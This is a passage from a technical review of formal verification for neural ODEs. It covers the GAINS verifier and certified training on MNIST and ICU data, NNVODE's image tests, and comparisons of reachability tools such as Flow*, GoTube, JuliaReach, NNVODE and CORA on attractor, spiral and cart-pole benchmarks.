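- If δ lies between 2^(−p) and 1, it accepts the step and keeps the step size.
- If δ is above 1, it rejects the step and repeats it at half the size.

In the example, the estimate grows with the square of the step size, so p is 2, and the three starts lead to steps of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The restricted solver takes at most α times as many steps as the original, provided the original never changes its step by more than a factor of α at once. Zeqiri and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between classifiers with the two kinds of solver.

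### A graph of solver paths

A set of inputs now leads to finitely many solver paths, but the number of paths can still triple with every step. The verifier, GAINS, merges paths that reach the same time with the same step size. It builds a graph whose nodes are pairs of time and step size, and each node stores a box that contains every state the solver can have there. From each node, GAINS performs one solver step on the whole box, bounds δ, and adds an edge for every decision that a δ within those bounds could trigger.

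The experiments use a shortest step of 0.02 and a final time of 1, for which the paper's formula allows about 280 nodes. Zeqiri and colleagues bound the number of solver steps by roughly the square of the number of nodes. But each node has at most three successors, so with boxes alone the work grows only linearly with the number of nodes.

Wrapping enlarges boxes here, as it does in continuous time. With ten fixed Euler steps for the two-neuron network, their half-width reaches 0.26 by t = 1. GAINS therefore also computes linear bounds like those used for activation functions and substitutes them backwards, step by step, until they depend only on the starting state. For the same ten steps, this gives a half-width of about 0.062, almost exactly matching the range of the Euler outputs.

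If several paths lead back to the same node, substitution gives several linear upper bounds on the same output, and the verifier has to replace them with one. GAINS uses the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and bounds the ReLU from above with a straight line. For example, let z lie between −1 and 1, and let the two bounds be a = z and b = 0.5z + 0.1. Then b − a lies between −0.4 and 0.6, where ReLU(x) is at most 0.6(x + 0.4), so the merged bound is 0.7z + 0.3. It equals the larger of the two bounds at both ends of the interval for z.

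Linear programming gives tighter merged bounds in up to 75 dimensions, but in tests by Zeqiri and colleagues it took about 100,000 times as long. Certifying one image requires several hundred merges in up to 512 dimensions.

### Certified training

Even a good bounding method produces wide enclosures if the network's weights magnify every interval. Certified training adds the computed worst case to the training objective, so training favors weights that keep the enclosures narrow. GAINS follows only a few sampled solver paths during training, because building the whole graph for every image would take too long. Verification after training uses the whole graph, so the sampling doesn't weaken the final guarantee.

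Zeqiri and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each classifier had two convolutional layers followed by a neural ODE with 512 states. On 1,000 test images, they measured the accuracy on unaltered images, the accuracy under a strong attack, and the share of images proved to be classified correctly under every possible alteration. An attack can miss a harmful alteration, and a proof can fail on a robust image, so the true robust accuracy lies between the last two. The table gives means over three runs. Pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1.

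| Training | Unaltered | Attack, ±0.1 | Proved, ±0.1 | Attack, ±0.2 | Proved, ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 59.4% | 0% |
| GAINS, up to ±0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, up to ±0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |

Training on attacked images may well have produced the most robust network at ±0.1, but the verifier could prove nothing about it. GAINS lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy to less than 3 points at ±0.1. The guarantee depends heavily on the training range, since the network trained up to ±0.11 had almost no proved accuracy at ±0.2.

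On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, ordinary accuracy fell more, from 88.6 to 75.1 per cent, and provable accuracy at ±0.1 was 62.5 per cent.

In a third experiment, Zeqiri and colleagues used intensive-care records to predict a patient's last measurements without the data from the preceding 6, 12 or 24 hours. They counted a prediction as robust if altering the inputs could raise its error by at most 10 per cent plus 0.01. With a 24-hour gap and alterations of up to 0.1, the verifier could not prove any of the standard network's predictions robust. Most measurements had a standard deviation of 1, so these alterations were small. After GAINS training with alterations of up to 0.1, the verifier proved 68.0 per cent of predictions robust, and the average error rose only from 0.512 to 0.515. Training with alterations of up to 0.2 raised the share proved robust to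 89.4 per cent and the average error to 0.537.

The differential equations in all these networks use ReLU. GAINS could in principle also bound tanh and the sigmoid with lines, but the experiments don't test how well that works inside a neural ODE.

### Does the solver affect robustness?

Zeqiri and colleagues criticise the earlier work with NNVODE for analysing the differential equation but ignoring the solver. They cite a 2020 finding by Yifei Huang and others that neural ODEs seemed robust only with adaptive solvers. The attacks may have failed because the solver gave them misleading gradients, rather than because the networks were robust.

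They also attacked the step sizes. With perturbations of ±0.1, they could change the solver's path for 98.9 per cent of images with standard training, and still for 65 to 73 per cent with GAINS training, so a verifier of the solver can't consider just one path. The result is weaker evidence that the path affects the label, because two paths with small errors end near the same exact solution. The tolerance in the experiments was 0.005, summed over all states. An enclosure of the exact flow with a wide margin would probably cover such a solver too, but a proof would need a guaranteed bound on the solver's error, which the tolerance doesn't provide.

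### The 2022 MNIST tests

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested NNVODE on six MNIST classifiers, three with only fully connected layers around the neural ODE and three with convolutional layers. For each attack they chose 50 images at random and checked whether the label stayed the same under every allowed alteration. Some attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.5, 1 or 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Others could change only 80 pixels, but by up to 2.55, 12.75 or 25.5. The table shows the strongest attack of each kind, with the average time per image.

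| Classifier | States in the neural ODE | Proved, all pixels ±2 | Time | Proved, 80 pixels ±25.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 98% | 0.12 s | 98% | 0.03 s |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 98% | 0.21 s | 98% | 0.04 s |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 96% | 0.50 s | 96% | 0.07 s |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 86% | 17.6 s | 78% | 4.5 s |
| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 100% | 294 s | 100% | 182 s |
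| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 100% | 1,736 s | 100% | 779 s |

Across all attacks, the share of images proved robust ranged from 78 to 100 per cent, and the time taken ranged from about 0.02 to 1,736 seconds. With a sample of 50 images, the true share could still be about 94 per cent when the measured share is 100 per cent.

These figures look better than those of GAINS, but the tasks were much easier. An alteration of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255 is less than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, about a thirteenth of the smallest alteration in the GAINS tests. The larger alterations reached that smallest GAINS size, 0.1, but only on 80 of the 784 pixels. The share of robust images also includes wrongly labelled images whose label never changes, whereas the proved accuracy of GAINS requires the correct label. In NNVODE's favour, its networks needed no special training.

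Every neural ODE in these six classifiers is linear. As in the linear cruise-control model, each ODE's layers multiply out to a single matrix A, so the state at the final time of 1 is e^A times the starting state, plus a constant. Each ODE is therefore equivalent to one ordinary linear layer, and each classifier is equivalent to a feed-forward network with all its nonlinearity in the other layers.

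The tests therefore avoid the difficulty of enclosing tanh or the sigmoid inside a differential equation. They show that the tool can process thousands of state variables when the flow is linear. This is little evidence of how it would perform on large nonlinear neural ODEs, since it took minutes on nonlinear ones with only five states. The linear problem is also smaller than its 2,704 states suggest, because the matrix A passes through a layer of 10 neurons, so e^A can be found using 10 × 10 matrices.

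### Work since 2023

Several projects from 2025 try to make neural ODEs robust through stability, including *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* and *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, which encourages nearby trajectories to approach each other during training. A training penalty alone doesn't certify robustness, because a certificate requires a proved bound on the spread of trajectories around each image.

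Sayed and colleagues built TNODEV partly because earlier verification tools for neural ODEs made only one reachability calculation and did not refine the input set when the result was inconclusive. TNODEV's image tests again used classifiers with a linear neural ODE. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of NNV, the tool that NNVODE extended. The main additions cover altered weights, video networks and graph networks, along with a probabilistic mode for problems too hard for deterministic methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists neural ODEs among the models that NNV supports.

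Certified training has also been applied to robotics. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* makes the reachable-set calculation differentiable, so training can adjust the weights of a dynamics model or a controller to shrink the set. On a randomly initialised discrete-time model with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, its software ran about 100 times as fast as a baseline that produced comparably tight enclosures. Splitting the starting set and processing the pieces in parallel made the enclosures much smaller and increased running time only modestly.

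## How the tools compare on the same networks

Researchers have compared reachability tools on only a few continuous-time networks, mainly a spiral with two states, an attractor with five states and a cart-pole system with twelve. Each published comparison comes from a group testing its own tool. A fourth network, with five neurons and an external input, dates from 2018 but appears in none of the comparisons below.

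### The 2018 benchmarks

Musau and Johnson proposed two networks as test problems. The first approximates a fixed-point attractor, the simple system x′ = −0.2x and y′ = −0.3y, whose trajectories all converge to one resting state. The network comes from Trischler and D'Eleuterio's *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015). They trained a feed-forward network to reproduce the rates of change, then used matrix algebra to turn it into a CTRNN with two output neurons and three hidden ones.

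The second network has five neurons and models a damped pendulum driven by an outside force. A. Delgado and others trained it on 20 seconds of the pendulum's response to random forcing. In simulations by Musau and Johnson, both networks followed their targets closely, with a largest error of 0.0096 for the attractor and 0.0022 for the pendulum.

Musau and Johnson then tried to compute reachtubes with Flow\* and C2E2, and both tools failed. They say that verification tools are sensitive to stiffness, but they did not test whether stiffness caused the failures. They also do not report the settings or the starting sets.

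For the attractor, stiffness is an unlikely cause. Near the origin, its two fastest processes have rates of about 0.30 and 0.19, and the time constant of 10⁶ adds three more processes with a rate of 10⁻⁶. Such a large gap slows a solver only if the fast processes force it to take many tiny steps over the period of interest. Here the fastest process takes more than three units of time, and the longest published reachtube for this network covers ten units.

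The pendulum network's time constant and activation function have to be inferred, because the proposal states neither. A time constant of 1 and a tanh activation fit very well. With those choices, the linearised network oscillates at 3.15 radians per unit of time and decays at a rate of 0.23, compared with 3.12 and 0.25 for the linearised pendulum. The network's other three eigenvalues have real parts between −0.4 and −2.1, so it is not stiff near the origin either.

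The slowly decaying oscillation does rotate, however, and it shrinks by only 36 per cent in one full turn, whereas the two-neuron network shrinks about 23-fold. With so little contraction to offset the rotation, wrapping is a more plausible cause than stiffness, but the paper doesn't give the settings needed to confirm this.

Anyone computing a reachtube for the pendulum network also has to choose a starting set and a general bound on the input. The proposal gives only a single starting state and a family of sine-shaped inputs.

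For the attractor, Musau and Johnson print a matrix B that repeats several entries of another matrix, A. With this B, the origin is a saddle point, and most trajectories leave it at a rate of about 1.09. Their simulations did converge to the origin, so their model files probably contain the right matrix. The calculations below use the B given by Trischler and D'Eleuterio.

### Five states, two of which matter

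Let q be the two output states of the attractor network and h the three hidden states. The equations are

q′ = −q/τ + A tanh(h)
h′ = −h/τ + BA tanh(h),

with τ = 10⁶. Multiplying the first equation by B and subtracting it from the second makes the tanh terms cancel:

(h − Bq)′ = −(h − Bq)/τ.

The mismatch c = h − Bq therefore decays like e^(−t/τ). Over ten units of time it changes by a thousandth of one per cent, so for practical purposes it is constant. What remains is a two-dimensional system,

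q′ = A tanh(Bq + c),

which is a small neural ODE with three hidden neurons.

Trischler and D'Eleuterio always start the network with h = Bq + θ, where θ is a bias vector whose entries are all below 0.00014, so the mismatch is practically zero. They show that the hidden states stay close to this relation for any time much shorter than τ. They explain that this is necessary because otherwise two trajectories that start at different points of the same path would not match.

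With zero mismatch, the network is also nearly linear. At the origin, the matrix AB has rows (−0.190, −0.002) and (−0.016, −0.302), with diagonal entries close to the target rates of −0.2 and −0.3. Away from the origin, the curvature of the first hidden neuron's tanh largely cancels that of the third. The dynamics have almost no rotation, so this form of the benchmark is easier than the two-neuron network.

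A box around all five states is a different problem, because it allows h and q to vary independently. If every state starts within 0.01 of zero, the entries of c can be as large as 0.025, and each value of c gives the network a different resting state. The outputs can therefore settle away from the origin, by as much as 0.12 for the first and 0.13 for the second. By t = 10, the true reachable set is already more than ten times as wide as the starting box in both directions. If only the outputs vary by 0.01 and the hidden states follow from them, the outputs are within about 0.0015 and 0.0006 of zero by t = 10.

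In the extreme case h = 0, the outputs stay where they are because, apart from the negligible decay term, the equations do not depend on their values. The polynomial conversion of tanh networks produced a similar permanent mismatch, but its extra states were artificial. The states here are real states of the network, so a sound tool has to include them if the starting set does.

NNV's current tutorial uses a full box of this kind, centred at q = (0.215, −0.586) and h = (0.8, 0.523, 0.5), which gives a mismatch of about (0.48, 0.61, 0.87). With the benchmark's weights and time constant, the first output initially falls at a rate of 1.27, about 30 times as fast as with zero mismatch. The trajectory then moves toward a resting state near q = (−1.42, −2.23) rather than the origin.

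According to the tutorial, the user should see the initial uncertainty shrink as the system converges. In the plot it draws, of the two outputs, the opposite should happen. The starting half-width is 0.01, and the true half-widths eventually reach about 0.023 and 0.064. (A comment in the tutorial's code gives the decay term as −x, as if the time constant were 1. That network would indeed shrink the set, but it would not be the 2018 benchmark.)

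On this benchmark, much of a tube's widening can come from the trajectories themselves spreading apart, so a widening tube does not necessarily mean the method has failed. Only a comparison with simulated trajectories from the same box can separate this spread from the method's over-approximation.

### Cart-poles with neural controllers

Gruenbacher and colleagues tested LRT-NG, their tool based on the spread of nearby trajectories, on two controllers that balance a pole on a cart. One controller was a neural ODE of the CTRNN type, and the other was a liquid time-constant network. Each adds eight neurons to the four states of the cart and pole. The starting radius of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to 0.1 mm for the cart and 0.006 degrees for the pole.

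LRT-NG computed a reachtube for the neural ODE up to t = 1. Flow\* and CAPD, a library that integrates differential equations with intervals, got no further than t = 0.135. LRT failed too.

The result for the liquid network is less clear because the paper gives two horizons for LRT-NG. In the text, LRT-NG reaches t = 0.57, but the results table and the figure stop at 0.35. Flow\* blew up before 0.29 and CAPD before 0.33. LRT-NG outlasted both in either case, but its lead is large only if 0.57 is right.

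Gruenbacher and colleagues later tested GoTube, their statistical tool, on the same two systems, with 0.35 as the shorter horizon. They also extended both tests to ten seconds. They measured each tube by its average volume, which is hard to interpret in twelve dimensions, so the table also gives, in brackets, the radius of a ball with the same volume.

| Controller and horizon | LRT-NG | GoTube |
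|---|---|---|
| CTRNN, 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (0.0061) | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ (0.0018) |
| Liquid network, 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (0.0020) | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ (0.0009) |
| CTRNN, 10 s | blew up | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.026) |
| Liquid network, 10 s | blew up | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ (0.021) |

GoTube's figures are for 99 per cent confidence in the first two rows and 95 per cent in the others. In the first row, GoTube's volume is about three million times smaller than LRT-NG's, which corresponds to a radius 3.5 times smaller. Part of that gap comes from wrapping in LRT-NG. Another part could be reachable states that GoTube's samples missed, since its calculation can overstate the confidence in high dimensions. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody knows the true volume.

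The ten-second tubes have an average radius of 0.026, which is more than 200 times the starting radius but still small enough to be useful for a pole that starts almost upright.

Gruenbacher and colleagues also ran GoTube on three other systems: an unstable linear system with a CTRNN controller, an inverted pendulum with a CTRNN controller, and a 16-state CTRNN trained to oscillate. (In the unrelated 2018 pendulum benchmark, the network imitates the pendulum instead of controlling it.) They state that no other tool could handle these models but don't explain how the other tools failed.

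For the 16-state network, even GoTube's result is uncertain, because the text gives the volume as 2.1 × 10⁻³ and a figure caption gives it as 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸. In 16 dimensions, these volumes correspond to radii of about 0.74 and 0.005. The neurons' tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the first tube would be nearly useless and the second tight.

### Four tools in 2022

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They tested NNVODE, which uses zonotopes for nonlinear networks, against Flow\* and JuliaReach, which use Taylor models, and against GoTube. All four ran on the same desktop computer with a limit of two hours per calculation. The cart-pole model came from the LRT-NG paper, though they do not say which of that paper's controllers they used. The table gives times in seconds and omits the smaller starting sets for the spirals, which gave similar times.

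| Network | Horizon | Starting set | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | ±0.1 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | ±0.1 | timeout | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Attractor | 0.5 | ±0.01 | timeout | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Attractor | 2.5 | ±0.01 | timeout | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Attractor | 10 | ±0.01 | timeout | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
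| Cart-pole | 0.1 | ±0.0001 | timeout | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cart-pole | 1 | ±0.0001 | timeout | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cart-pole | 2 | ±0.0001 | timeout | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

Four years after the first attempt, three tools could enclose the attractor's states over ten units of time, and two of them did so deterministically in under half a minute. On the cart-pole, JuliaReach was about 23 times as fast as NNVODE and 86 times as fast as GoTube. It also covered twice the time span that LRT-NG had in 2020, if the controller was the same. The 2020 test did not include JuliaReach, so it showed only that LRT-NG beat the other tools tested.

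The paper compares the sizes of the tubes in plots and a description, but gives no numbers. JuliaReach computed the smallest tubes on every network except the linear spiral. GoTube's were the largest in most cases, and it did worse relative to the other tools as the models became more complex.

That last finding is partly due to the tolerance μ, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set to 1.5, whereas GoTube's developers had used 1.1 for their volume comparisons. At 1.5, the resulting ball is 50 per cent too wide even with a perfect sample. In twelve dimensions, going from 1.1 to 1.5 increases the volume about 41-fold. A larger μ also needs fewer samples, which shortens GoTube's running times. The hardware probably lengthened them, because GoTube relies on a graphics processor and the description of the desktop computer mentions none.

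Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they are "not experts on every tool". They tried around three to five combinations of settings for each benchmark and kept the best result. They aimed to find tenfold or twentyfold differences between the tools, not to rank them precisely.

The choice of settings hurt Flow\* most, at least on the cart-pole. The cart-pole test used order 30 for the shortest horizon. A full polynomial of that order in twelve states and time has about 37 billion coefficients, so a timeout was almost inevitable. For the longest horizon, the test used order 8, which allows about 200,000 coefficients per state. The 2020 test used orders of at most four with steps as short as 10⁻⁶, and Flow\* blew up. Neither test covers moderate orders with moderate steps.

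Flow\*'s timeouts on the nonlinear spiral are harder to explain. With two states, a full polynomial of order 20 has only 1,771 coefficients, and at a step size of 0.002, Flow\* had 1.4 seconds for each of the 5,000 steps. Something other than the dimension must have slowed it down, perhaps the way it handles the written-out tanh terms.

GoTube's missing result on the linear spiral is also odd, and the paper does not explain it. The method needs only simulated trajectories and their derivatives, which are easy to compute for a linear system, so a problem with the software or its configuration seems more likely than a limit of the method.

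NNVODE's advantage on the attractor is also somewhat uncertain. Its running time rises from 1.3 to 6.6 seconds as the horizon grows from 0.5 to 2.5, but by only another 0.9 seconds as the horizon grows from 2.5 to 10. A method that takes equal steps should not behave like that, so the settings may have changed between runs. The appendix lists the settings for the other three tools but not for NNVODE.

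### Interval boxes against CORA and NNV

Sayed and colleagues published the next comparison in 2025, testing their interval method against CORA and NNV on the nonlinear spiral up to t = 1 and on the attractor up to t = 2. The table gives the tightness scores (lower is better), with three for the attractor because they looked at three pairs of states.

| Method | Spiral, time | Spiral, score | Attractor, time | Attractor, scores |
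|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, full set | 19.6 s | 1.61 | 13.2 s | 1.33, 1.11, 1.13 |
| CORA, boundary only | 70.8 s | 1.15 | 109.1 s | 1.18, 0.99, 1.08 |
| NNV, full set | 17.3 s | 1.71 | 12.0 s | 2.52, 8.74, 2.43 |
| Intervals, full set | 0.66 s | 24.59 | 0.83 s | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |
| Intervals, boundary only | 2.84 s | 12.05 | 7.06 s | 2.29, 2.30, 1.79 |

Starting from the full set, the interval method was about 30 times as fast as CORA on the spiral and 16 times as fast on the attractor. It was 26 and 14 times as fast as NNV, respectively. The main speedup figures in the presentation differ because they compare different variants of the methods. For instance, the 131-fold speedup over CORA on the attractor compares the interval method's fast full-set calculation with CORA's slow boundary calculation. For the spiral, a fair total would also include the time to compute the reachtube that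 supplies the Jacobian bounds.

The interval method was fast on the spiral, but its score was 15 times as high as CORA's (lower is better), so it is a poor choice there unless the safety margin is wide. On the attractor, it scored better than NNV in all three projections. This result reflects the test more than any general difference between boxes and zonotopes, for two reasons.

NNV passes nonlinear neural ODEs to CORA, so the two tools should give much the same sets with the same settings. But NNV's score in the second projection is almost eight times CORA's. The settings, or the conversion of the sets afterwards, must account for the difference, so judging zonotopes by NNV's figures alone would lead to the wrong conclusion.

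The other reason is the location of the sets. The plots at t = 2 show the fifth neuron above 2.3, but with zero mismatch the plotted outputs would put it below 1.9. The starting set must therefore have been well away from h = Bq + θ. Tanh is almost flat above 2.3, so this neuron passes on very little uncertainty.

The interval method would give much looser bounds near the origin than around the plotted states. The weights between the hidden neurons are large, and their effects nearly cancel. The first and third hidden neurons act on themselves with weights of −1.59 and 1.39 and on each other with weights of 1.79 and −1.24. The interval bounds do not account for this cancellation, so they separate at a rate of about 2.0 per unit of time at the origin, compared with only 0.09 around the plotted states. Small boxes around the origin would initially grow about sevenfold in each unit of time,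 while the true set takes all ten units to grow about tenfold.

CORA's boundary calculation has one score of 0.99. If the score is the area of the computed set divided by the area of a reference set, a sound enclosure can score below 1 only if the reference set is larger than the true set. Small differences between scores near 1 therefore mean little.

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Sayed and colleagues describe the method as particularly suited to high-dimensional and real-time applications. The claim is reasonable for speed, because running time grows slowly with the number of neurons. But tests on two networks, with two and five states, cannot establish whether the boxes remain useful in high dimensions, and the embedding's failure in TNODEV's image tests suggests that they often don't.

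### How far the results carry

The best-supported finding is that deterministic reachability works for small tanh networks when the starting set is small. Two independent tools, based on different methods, completed the attractor and the cart-pole. The ranking of the tools is much less certain. By the standard Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set for themselves, JuliaReach's lead on the cart-pole is large enough to take seriously, but NNVODE's fourfold lead on the attractor is too small.

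All the starting sets were narrow compared with the range over which tanh bends, so every tool started with an almost linear system. The tests measure how well the tools control wrapping and the build-up of small errors. They give little evidence about starting sets of half-width 0.5 or 1, where the nonlinear error dominates and methods such as polynomial zonotopes or splitting should matter most. A controller for a real cart-pole would have to handle sensor errors far larger than a tenth of a millimetre.

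The networks are also too few and too different to show how any tool scales. The cart-pole has twelve states to the attractor's five, but its starting set is smaller by a factor of 100 and its equations add the sines and cosines of the pole's motion. NNVODE took about 160 times as long per unit of simulated time on the cart-pole (up to t = 2) as on the attractor (up to t = 2.5), but these runs don't show how much of that is due to the extra states.

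Running times from different papers are not comparable because the hardware differed. LRT-NG ran on a laptop, GoTube on a workstation with a graphics processor, and the 2022 comparison on a desktop with older hardware. The papers also measure tightness differently, using average volume, plots or a score. Only the 2022 comparison covers Taylor models, zonotopes and sampling together, and it includes neither LRT-NG nor the interval method.

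The 2022 timings predate CORA v2026 and the current version of NNV, and the 2022 comparison used Flow\* 2.1.0. The 2026 cart-pole test of TNODEV does not update the ranking, because it compared rules for splitting the starting set within one tool.

A more informative test could use networks of the same size. It could start the attractor from two boxes, one around the origin and one around NNV's off-centre state, and widen each box until every tool fails. The width at which a tool fails depends less on the computer than its running time does, and simulations from the same box would show how much of the computed final width the trajectories actually reach. Adding the pendulum network, with an agreed starting set and input bound, would test the tools on rotation and a time-varying input, which the attractor lacks.
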